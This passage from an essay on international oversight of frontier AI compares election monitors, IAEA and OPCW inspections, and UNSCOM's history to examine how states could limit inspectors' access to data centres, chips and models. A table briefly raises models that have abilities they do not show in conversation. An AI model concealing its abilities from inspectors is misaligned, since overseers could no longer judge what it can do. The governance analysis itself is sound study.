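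### Evidence from election observation

Outsiders who study loans or inspections rarely know whether two cases were alike. Elections allow a closer test, because researchers can compare an observer's verdict with a separate rating of the election. Observers also depend on states, since they can come only if the government invites them.

*Double standards* (Dodsworth 2018) examined 633 national elections that Western groups observed between 1991 and 2012. It used country experts' ratings of election quality, which took into account such things as vote-buying and intimidation, to estimate how likely observers were to allege significant fraud. For a poor-quality election, scoring 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability was about 21% in sub-Saharan Africa and 47% elsewhere.

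The gap is less certain than it looks from those two numbers. When Dodsworth allowed for statistical uncertainty, the gap effectively disappeared for 1991 to 2001. It remained for 2002 to 2012, but only among elections that were questionable without being blatantly fraudulent. The observers' verdicts may also have influenced the experts' ratings, although Dodsworth argues that this should have made a double standard harder to find.

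It is not clear that dependence caused the regional difference. Measures of Western strategic interest, such as American military aid and a country's natural resources, did not explain it, and the apparent effect of military aid depended on a few elections. Fear of violence mattered more. In the later period, observers were on average 13 percentage points less likely to allege fraud if riots or protests over fraud had followed the previous election. So the study is fairly good evidence that observers treated similar elections differently, but much weaker evidence that they did so to please governments. It also leaves out elections where governments invited no Western observers, which probably include some of the worst.

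A larger project provides more direct evidence about member states. For *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Kelley (2012) collected data on 1,324 elections from 1975 to 2004 and coded reports and statements from more than 600 monitoring missions. Regional organisations with more non-democratic members were the least neutral. Kelley describes how powerful members and donors press monitors to tone down their criticism, sometimes for fear of damaging relations with the host government. Kelley found many cases of monitors being too lenient but no evidence that any had invented fraud. If an AI oversight body went wrong in the same way, its published findings would mostly be true, and its partiality would lie in what it left out.

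The evidence on courts is more mixed. *US Influence In International Trade Courts* cites one study in which judges at the European Court of Human Rights seemed uninfluenced by geopolitics, and others that suggest judges favour their own countries or similar ones. Individuals can bring cases to the European court, so its judges can learn that something may be wrong without a government's permission, which inspectors of data centres would often need.

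### Unequal risk, rival interests and the value of partial oversight

Defenders of unequal scrutiny can say that it often follows unequal risk. They would be disputing the third step, because states that pose different risks are not engaged in equal conduct. The IAEA has long planned inspections this way. Its older criteria set target detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the type of nuclear material and the purpose of the inspection (IAEA, 2014). A 20% target in one place and a 90% target in another can be neutral if the same material gets the same target everywhere. The 20% coverage in the closed state was different, because the state itself had caused it by keeping inspectors out.

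The agency now draws up a plan for each state using six factors, which mix risk with the agency's dependence on the state. A state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities affect what it could do, but the factors also include how far the state cooperates and whether the agency can use certain inspection measures there. Poor cooperation could be a good reason to inspect a state more, which would work against the bias in the two-state example, but the agency would need some cooperation to carry out the extra inspections.

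The IAEA says it applies the factors objectively, but it promises non-discrimination only among states with the same type of agreement. Most agreements cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear activity, while those of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states cover only selected facilities. An AI treaty could meet the same standard even if it let the United States and China choose which of their data centres to open to inspection, while every other state had to open all of theirs.

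Russia has long been suspicious of the state-by-state method, and by 2014 it had been raising questions at the agency's board meetings for two years, the Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported. In the *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia's delegate said the method would remain "merely an experiment" until the board had considered a full report, and warned against departures from impartiality. Russia has its own interests here, but asking for a published method is reasonable. The appeal to risk answers crude comparisons such as the one between Iran and France, but it does not justify coverage that varies because some states are better at saying no.

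Another reply is that states' interests may cancel out, because every state that wants a breach ignored has rivals that want it exposed. This accepts the second step but denies that the third follows. Some evidence supports this reply. Clark and Dolan cite earlier research in which aid from international organisations showed less political bias than aid from single governments, especially when the members had diverse goals. Rauf describes something similar at the IAEA's board, where Western governments dwell on Iran's failures to cooperate while Russia and China emphasise its cooperation, so a careful listener could learn a good deal from hearing both.

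But this reply works better for debates and votes than for access, because rivals can offset each other's influence only over things they both control. China can demand a debate about an American data centre, but it can't let inspectors in. Rivalry can also make matters worse, as when Ethiopia's possible turn towards China and Russia encouraged Western governments to let the inquiry lapse. If the United States and China each restricted the body to 20% coverage, it would treat them alike but miss most breaches in both. A small state with no powerful friends might still face the full 80%.

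The last reply is that even if all four steps are correct, a partial overseer may still be better than none. In the two-state example, the body finds ten of twenty breaches, and without it all twenty might go undetected. This is a serious point, but its strength depends on what governments do with the findings. If each discovery halts a training run, the open state loses eight runs and the closed state only two, which gives the closed state an advantage. A government that cared mainly about the race might prefer no overseer.

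Kelley's figures suggest that the quality of a partial overseer matters a great deal. Elections were acceptable 61% of the time with good monitors present, 49% with only poor ones, and 48% with none. Kelley counted an organisation as good if it criticised highly problematic elections at least half the time, so even a good one could fail to criticise up to half of them. Some of the difference may be because good monitors go to countries where elections were likely to improve anyway. Still, lenient monitors made almost no visible difference, and Kelley warns that their approval can help illegitimate leaders stay in power.

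Governments may also seek out lenient monitors. Bush, Cottiero and Prather's *Zombies ahead* argues that countries are more likely to host lenient monitors if they have ties to autocratic powers and belong to authoritarian regional organisations. If frontier AI had several competing inspectorates, a closed state could invite the most lenient one and show its clean report to everyone else.

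## Access to data centres, chips and models

In the last example, coverage was 80% in the open state and 20% in the closed state because the open state let inspectors in and the closed state mostly kept them out. Inspectors could want access to data centres, to chips and the records of who bought them, and to models. Different governments and companies may control each of these.

| Access to | Who can grant it | Who can stop it | How quickly |
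|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The host state, which can compel the operator | The host state, or the operator if the state does not compel it | Within hours, at the border or the gate |
| Chips and their records | The operator for the chips; the manufacturer and the exporting state for sales records | Any of these, or the host state | Within days for seals and cameras, but nobody can take back records the body has copied |
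| Models | The developer, unless its home state forbids it | The developer or its home state | Within a day, unless the weights are public |

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have decades of experience of getting into sites, and of governments keeping them out.

### How nuclear inspectors get in

The type of agreement a state has signed determines what IAEA inspectors may see. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Liou explains in *Legally bound* that the state must then declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the agency must verify that none of it goes into weapons.

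Nuclear inspectors have to announce most of their visits. East Germany's inspection agreement (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972) required at least 24 hours' notice for some inspections and at least a week for others. It also provided for consultations if the government thought inspectors were concentrating unduly on particular facilities. A week's notice would be more of a problem with a training run than it is with uranium, which leaves traces that inspectors can swab from surfaces long afterwards.

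A government may also turn down individual inspectors. Iran rejected several experienced ones before the 2025 war. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the move "unprecedented", but the board took no action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

A comprehensive agreement works best when the state's declaration is complete. After the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, its board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol, which is voluntary, lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, visit research centres that hold no nuclear material, and take environmental samples. Liou counted 181 states with comprehensive agreements in 2022, of which 135 also had the protocol. In June 2026 the EU (2026) told the agency's board that inspectors had reached their strongest conclusion, which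 covers both declared and undeclared material, for 75 states and were still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements. The agency has therefore been able to give its full assurance for only a little over half of the states that granted the wider access.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states each offer a list of facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) chooses which to inspect. According to the IAEA, these states can also choose which parts of the Additional Protocol to accept, while a state with a comprehensive agreement must accept all of it or none. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept inspections only of the items named in their agreements.

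States with almost no nuclear activity got lighter terms from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the original version of their protocol, the agency could not receive declarations from them or inspect them. In 2005 its board recognised this as a weakness and revised the text. An AI treaty might reasonably exempt states with little compute, also to save effort, and end up with the same gap. That gap would probably matter sooner, because a company can build a data centre much faster than a reactor.

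### North Korea's refusal in 1993

If the IAEA finds discrepancies in a state's declaration, it can demand a special inspection, including at undeclared sites. It first tried this in North Korea.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. It then showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) recounts that the IAEA's chemical analysis pointed to several operations, and therefore to more plutonium. The analysis couldn't show whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellites had photographed two camouflaged buildings that might have held the waste needed to settle the question, but North Korea refused to open them, saying they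 were military.

The agency's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection in February 1993. The board backed him within four days and gave North Korea three months to comply. In March North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June and accepted ordinary inspections of the seven sites it had declared, but kept the two buildings closed. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

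The United States then negotiated a deal in which North Korea agreed to freeze its known programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors worth about $4 billion. The deal delayed the agency's access to the two buildings by at least five years. The agency was unhappy with this delay, but its only role in the deal was to monitor the freeze. Fischer reports that critics feared other states would follow North Korea's example, though none had a credible alternative.

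The freeze lasted until December 2002. On 22 December North Korea began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors to leave. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency had never had a complete picture of the country's nuclear activities.

The search for 20,000 missing chips could go the same way. The body might prove from its own figures that chips were missing but never learn how much it mattered. North Korea also shows that a state can accept inspections at seven sites while refusing them at two others, which makes it harder for other governments to agree that it has stopped cooperating.

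### Iran since 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of the planned inspection, which never took place, and the United States later joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation. In September it agreed with the agency to restart inspections, but announced that it would suspend this agreement too when UN sanctions returned, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. In November 2025 the agency's board told Iran to comply "fully and without qualification". According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025), 19 of the 35 members voted in favour, China, Russia and Niger voted against, and 12 abstained.

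By February 2026, IAEA inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear facility in Iran at least once, except a power plant still under construction, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. They had not visited any of the bombed ones. The IAEA (2026) quotes Iran as writing that month that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". A new war with the United States began at the end of the month, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) notes that the agency stopped its verification work under the safeguards agreement after 28 February. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its agreement "under any circumstances", according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026).

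By November 2026, IAEA inspectors had returned only to the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Grossi told the board the previous quarter's only inspections had been there. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which it had last estimated at 440.9 kilograms.

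Iran says it refuses inspectors access because the United States sits on the agency's board, would learn what they found, and might use it to choose targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and say that nothing technical prevents a visit. Iran's fear is plausible, since American aircraft have already bombed the sites. But it is also a convenient excuse for a government that may be hiding uranium, and inspectors who are kept out cannot tell which reason matters more.

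An AI oversight body could meet the same objection, because a floor plan showing a data centre's power supply and cooling would be useful to an attacker. The body could promise to keep such plans from its member states, but its council would want evidence before condemning anyone, and the most suspicious members would probably want the most detail.

### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

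The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors stronger rights of entry, at least on paper. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not that member has declared the site. The accused state must allow the inspection and may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border.

The OPCW's executive council can stop a requested inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council has 41 members, so at least 31 must vote against the inspection. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, but this does not lower the threshold. If both sit on the council, nine of the other 39 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting.

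It makes a large difference whether members vote to approve an inspection or to block one. Suppose an AI body also had a council of 41, and a simple majority of its members had to approve each inspection. A host state could then block one if 21 members opposed it, abstained or were absent. Under the chemical weapons rule, the host would need 31 governments to take its side openly.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, as the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms. Yet members have accused each other of violations. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of doing so at Guantánamo Bay. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker,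 2002) lists politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the risk that the accused would demand an inspection in return as influences on any request. Some members had also portrayed such requests as an abuse of political power. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that no official OPCW investigation followed.

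The head of the OPCW (2025) reminded members that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" under the chemical weapons treaty. Members have preferred to request less formal missions, in places such as Syria, Germany, Malaysia and Britain. In some cases the host was the victim of a poisoning and wanted the inspectors there, so the inspectors did not need to enter a suspect's territory. An invited mission of this kind would help with an AI accident whose effects had crossed a border, but not with a secret training run.

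Tucker's third reason would be especially strong in AI. If the United States demanded to inspect a Chinese data centre, China could demand an inspection in return within hours. American developers have more data centres and more secrets to protect, so Washington would have to be very sure of its suspicion before making the demand.

Many members have also not made the administrative preparations that a surprise inspection requires. The treaty obliges them to give inspectors visas valid for at least two years. By the end of May 2025, 144 of the 193 members had issued or promised such visas, or did not require them. Another 29 gave visas for a year or less, and 20 had sent incomplete information or none. Fifty-one had not named the airports or crossings that inspectors should use, and 107 had sent no information about radio frequencies. Much of this is probably neglect, since officials have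 little reason to hurry preparations for a kind of inspection that has never happened. Even so, inspectors could reach some countries sooner than others, although they have the same legal rights in all 193.

### What other treaties have done

For thirteen years, starting late in the Cold War, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) opens with this arrangement and examines how typical it was, using an Uppsala University database of 99 verification and compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

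The study separates treaties whose members inspect each other from those that use a new or existing organisation. Two-party treaties relied on mutual inspection 95% of the time and on an organisation's inspectors 4.9%. Treaties with many parties used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that states find it harder to dismiss an organisation's findings as political.

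Organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. The study recommends that an AI treaty rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring of compute, with visits as a backstop. This would make the body less reliant on visas, though the host could still disable the equipment, as North Korea did. Like satellites, remote monitoring would also show more about chips than about models.

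These figures support only a modest conclusion, because the data stop in 2015 and the analysis came out of a two-day research event. If the percentages refer to mechanisms, 4.9% of at most 99 is no more than four cases, so reclassifying one or two would noticeably change the comparison. The 47.4% also means that treaties with many parties used something other than an organisation's inspectors slightly more than half the time. Most importantly, the database records what states agreed to, which can be far from what they do, as the challenge inspection shows.

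Mutual inspection deserves more credit than it gets in the study. American inspectors at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors in Utah had much the same rights, and each government knew that if it expelled the other's inspectors, its own would probably have to leave. If the United States and China alone agreed to limit training, they might trust their own inspectors more than an international body's. Every other state would then have to rely on what the two governments reported.

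### Who may test a model

A government can quickly stop foreigners from using a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

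The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Before then, it had authorised release to certain trusted partners. The government did not publish the order, so its legal basis is hard to assess. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. Export laws had governed transfers of sensitive technology, but the department applied them to people who were only using a model.

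Most of an international oversight body's staff would be foreigners to any one government. If its staff had been testing Fable 5 on 12 June, they would have lost access along with Anthropic's customers. A narrower order could have been worse for the body's neutrality. If the US government had licensed only Americans, or only testers from friendly countries, the body could have kept testing, but with a team that Washington had in effect selected. Its reports on American models would then come only from people Washington trusted, while its full staff would still report on models from other countries.

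The US government has arranged early access to leading models. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine them up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework, the export order and a request that led OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 together work like a licensing system. The government could share what it learns with an international body or withhold it. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

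The European Commission relies instead on control of its market, because few frontier developers work on EU territory but nearly all want European customers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company that refuses the Commission's testers therefore risks losing a large market. This threat works less well on a company whose own government has forbidden it to cooperate. The Commission could keep that company's model out of Europe, but it still wouldn't know what the model could do. A new international body would have no market of its own, so it could make the same threat only if its members agreed to close theirs.

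China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology that developers have already made public. Under the draft, an outside tester could question a Chinese model without a licence but would need one to take a restricted model's unpublished weights to a laboratory abroad. The draft is milder in this respect than the American order, which covered even ordinary use, but China could later add to the list.

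### Secrecy and managed access

Developers and governments have good reasons to be wary of inspectors. Unlike a reactor, a model can be copied, and an inspector who copied its weights would have the whole product. Training methods are valuable too, and an inspector could remember them without copying anything. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspector might well leave to work for a rival of a company he or she had inspected. The same data centre may also run models for a country's armed forces, and the host could then refuse access because the site is military, as North Korea did in 1993. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method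 for the Biological Weapons Convention over a similar worry, that it might expose proprietary information.

The usual answer is managed access, in which inspectors see only what they need to settle a particular question. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and may offer an alternative to full access, but it must still make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied. The treaty's Verification Annex suggests steps such as covering equipment, removing papers, or letting inspectors choose a limited number of buildings to inspect. The British government tested managed access at its own sites. According to Tucker, its main lesson was that "no building is so sensitive" that inspectors can't have some form of access.

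The annex also suggests logging off computers. That is reasonable in a chemical plant, where inspectors can take a sample and test it for banned substances, but in a data centre the computers are what they have come to examine. Managed access to AI would have to control what the computers reveal:

| Question | What inspectors would need | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Are the missing chips here? | Serial numbers of chips picked at random | The software and data on them |
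| Are the chips busy with a run that nobody declared? | Replies to timed cryptographic challenges | The content of the computation |
| Can the model help someone attack a computer network? | Its answers to test questions, on the developer's machines | The weights and training data |
| Does the model have abilities it does not show in conversation? | Retraining it or examining its weights | Very little, though the weights need not leave the building |

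Managed access looks promising for the questions about chips, which have definite answers, but it works less well for models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while much of a chemical inspector's job is to find out whether a substance is present. Inspectors making such judgements will usually want to ask follow-up questions, and each one may require another negotiation.

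These negotiations favour the host. It knows the building, proposes the restrictions and has less reason to hurry. A challenge inspection can last at most 84 consecutive hours unless the host agrees to extend it, so two days of argument over a locked room could use up more than half the time. A government with experienced lawyers and engineers would probably narrow an inspection further than a small state could, even if both were honest.

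The chemical weapons treaty has a partial remedy for this, which an AI treaty could copy. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation the state gave them, and it goes to every member. Members could then tell whether a finding of "no violation" followed a full search or a restricted one, which would stop a state from presenting a restricted inspection as proof of compliance. The requirement wouldn't give inspectors any more access.

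### When one host refuses

Suppose the body can make 120 inspections a year and four host states have 30 data centres each, so it inspects every data centre once a year. If one state then closes its borders to inspectors, the body has 30 inspections to use elsewhere.

If the body uses the 30 visits elsewhere, each of the other three states gets 40 visits instead of 30. Their companies then face a third more scrutiny, although they have done nothing new, while companies in the closed state face none. If the body leaves the 30 visits unused, the three cooperative states are no worse off than before, but they are still the only ones inspected. It could restore equal treatment only by stopping inspections everywhere. The body has to choose one of these options even if it is unbiased.

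If one state shuts out inspectors, others may do the same. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022, and suspended its participation the following February over Western support for Ukraine. In June 2023, Wasil and colleagues report, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, so neither state could inspect the other. Both promised to respect the treaty's limits on warheads, but compliance became harder to confirm. In an AI treaty with many members, states that had kept their data centres open would have a similar reason to close them, because rivals would be learning about those data centres while revealing nothing about their own.

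A refusal would also affect models unevenly. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and test them, while the leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret. If both governments turned the body's testers away, it could still retrain the published Chinese models and look for hidden abilities, but it could examine the American ones only through the developers' ordinary services. It would probably find more faults in the Chinese models simply because their developers had published more.

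## Information from governments and from the body's own sources

Inspectors who may enter any building still have to know which one to visit, and they need figures to compare with what they find inside. In the case of the 20,000 missing chips, an exporting state's sales records showed that something was wrong but not where the chips had gone. The body could look for answers in six kinds of source:

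| Source | What it can show about compute | What it can show about models | Who can withhold, delay or distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State declarations | Declared data centres, chips and training runs | What developers have told their government | The state, or a developer that misleads it |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and smuggling routes | Secret projects and their purpose | The state that collected it |
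| Companies | Chip sales, cloud customers and power contracts | Test results, logs and the models themselves | The company, or a government that forbids disclosure |
| Whistleblowers | Where an undeclared run is taking place | Dangerous abilities and skipped tests | An employer or state that threatens them; they may also be mistaken |
| Public data | Building work, permits and satellite images | Published weights, papers and users' reports | Publishers, image sellers and censors |
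| The body's own sensors | Power use and traffic between chips | Almost nothing | The operator or host state, by disconnecting or tampering with them |

A state's declaration is the usual starting point, as it is in nuclear inspections. Even a false declaration is useful, because it commits the government to an account that other evidence may contradict. Nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, as Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These precedents weaken any objection from governments that the locations of their data centres are too sensitive to declare.

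Declarations about models are less reliable, because even an honest one could be wrong. A government would mostly be repeating what its developers had told it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even developers find it hard to verify many properties of their own models.

The body could learn more about an undeclared training run from an engineer who worked on it than from satellite images, including what the model was for and which tests the company had skipped. But whether that engineer could be fired or imprisoned for reporting it depends on national law, so the body will hear more about breaches in countries that protect whistleblowers. Public data have a similar bias, since local newspapers and planning notices reveal much more about new data centres in countries with a free press.

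### Chip sales, electricity, cloud records and satellite images

Companies already keep many of the records that an overseer of compute would want. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq found a good way to use such records. From 1996, both Iraq and its foreign suppliers had to report sales of equipment that could serve either civilian or weapons purposes. Inspectors compared the two sets of reports and checked the equipment when it entered the country and again after a factory had installed it. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN commissions that inspected Iraq, calls this method an enormous benefit.

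An AI body could match exporters' and importers' records of advanced chips in the same way, but only for chips that cross a border. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so there is usually a foreign seller's record and a customs record of them wherever they go. Chinese factories make most of Huawei's AI chips and Chinese customers buy most of them, so nearly all the records are in China. The body would therefore know more about the chips China imports than about those it makes. Smuggling and resale would make the records less reliable everywhere.

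Electricity companies know how much power a data centre draws. Several weeks at full load may mean a training run is under way, or that many people are using a finished model. The state owns China's main grid companies, so the government could release or withhold most of the country's figures at once. In the United States, the body would have to ask many separate utilities. A data centre that generates its own power might not appear in any utility's figures.

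Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many, and for how long. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check for that notice before supplying the chips. This design is sensible for rented compute but does much less when the developer owns the data centre, because the company would then be checking itself. Several of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute also build frontier models.

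Satellite images are the easiest of these records for the body to get on its own. In the 1990s the UN inspectors in Iraq relied almost entirely on governments for them, but by 2003 they could buy commercial images sharp enough to show details 60 centimetres across. Images of a data centre can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not which chips are inside. The companies that sell images also need their own government's permission to operate, and that government may restrict what they sell.

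### What intelligence agencies can add

Governments also watch each other with satellites, intercepted communications and spies. Arms-control treaties call the technical methods "national technical means", and the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them to check each other's compliance with their first limits on nuclear weapons.

Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence agencies and international inspectors have complementary strengths. States see inspectors as legitimate, so inspectors can enter sites openly, check what a state has declared, and confirm or disprove an allegation of cheating. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of secret activity, but someone then has to investigate those signs. Acton therefore considers sharing information between the two critical to effective verification,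 despite the risks to both.

A government's intelligence agency might intercept a message about a secret training run, which no inspector could do. But the agency could not enter a foreign data centre to count the chips, and other governments might not believe it if it simply announced what it knew.

The agency's main risk is that the suspect will work out where the information came from. A tip about one locked room in one data centre may identify the only engineer who could have described it. Carnegie and Carson (2020) find in *Nuclear Proliferation* that states often want to expose other states' violations but hold back to protect their sources. When the IAEA became better at keeping intelligence secret, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. But Carnegie and Carson warn that this secrecy gives the states with the information "a subtle form of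 influence" over the IAEA.

Inspectors risk being misled by an informant or taken for spies by the host state. Members of the IAEA argued over these risks in 1991, after the agency had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Maslov and Ustinov (2020), in *IAEA Verification Activities*, recount that the agency's head, Hans Blix, wanted to accept information from any source, including intelligence services. Blix said that an agency that listened only to officials in Baghdad would have been a "paper tiger". Western governments agreed, but the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, objected that this would legitimise espionage. In February 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could obtain additional information. It did not take up Blix's request that all members hand over what they knew about violations, so each government could still choose what to pass on.

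Maslov and Ustinov, Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, say that information from third parties lay behind almost all of the board's findings of non-compliance, from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011. That may be too strong, because in North Korea's case the agency's own chemical analysis exposed the false declaration. Still, the agency depends heavily on such tips to find undeclared sites. Baker says its inspectors have only limited information of their own for this purpose.

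### UNSCOM and American spying in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 after the Gulf War to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had unusually strong powers, including the right to inspect any place at any time, but at first it had no formal budget. Governments lent it almost all of its staff and paid their salaries. They also provided vehicles, helicopters and satellite images that their own analysts had interpreted. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane, painted in UN colours, free of charge.

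This help was valuable. Many countries sent their best experts in the early years, and the first team was in Iraq within two months. UNSCOM later supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. But UNMOVIC's retrospective describes a strong perception that the United States influenced UNSCOM, and Iraq barred American inspectors for a time.

UNSCOM used video cameras to monitor Iraqi factories and laboratories. From 1993 the cameras recorded onto tapes, which inspectors drove out to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the Americans who installed and maintained this system were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications. Most of what they intercepted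 had nothing to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM had not authorised the operation and gained nothing from it.

UNSCOM's leaders did approve a second eavesdropping operation, which used scanners to intercept the radio messages Iraqi security services sent to coordinate the hiding of weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States passed on the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information from UNSCOM's efforts had helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

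American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk that the operation would discredit international arms control. They went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high, discovery seemed unlikely, and they did not want to rely on a multinational body that might change how it worked. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation, but did not tell either of the two men who chaired UNSCOM while it was under way.

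Gellman's account of the hidden antennas relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly said that if the account was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers". The US government would neither confirm the account nor repeat its earlier denials.

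Iraq had banned UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998, before the spying was revealed, and UNSCOM's staff left shortly before the December air strikes. But the spying reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return, and Arms Control Today wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" its credibility. The British Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* says that the decision to replace UNSCOM reflected allegations of partiality and spying. UN inspectors did not return until November 2002, and in their absence Iraq resumed banned work on missiles.

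Iraq had long complained that its enemies were using the inspectors to spy, while it hid weapons programmes from them. Gellman's reporting suggests that the complaint was true, though it also served Iraq's interests. An AI body would invite the same complaint if one member's technicians supplied its cameras or power meters.

### What UNMOVIC changed

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a review panel had recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. UNMOVIC hired nearly all its staff on UN contracts, trained inspectors from more than 50 countries, and paid for its work from Iraqi oil sales. It also bought its own equipment and satellite images.

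UNMOVIC accepted intelligence from governments but gave none back. Only its chairman and one intelligence officer received the information, according to the Washington Institute, a US research group. They could ask an informant to clarify a tip but would not tell the informant what inspectors had found.

UNMOVIC still depended on governments. The United States and France flew surveillance planes for it at no charge, and it kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Members of its advisory college served as individuals, but some expressed their countries' views.

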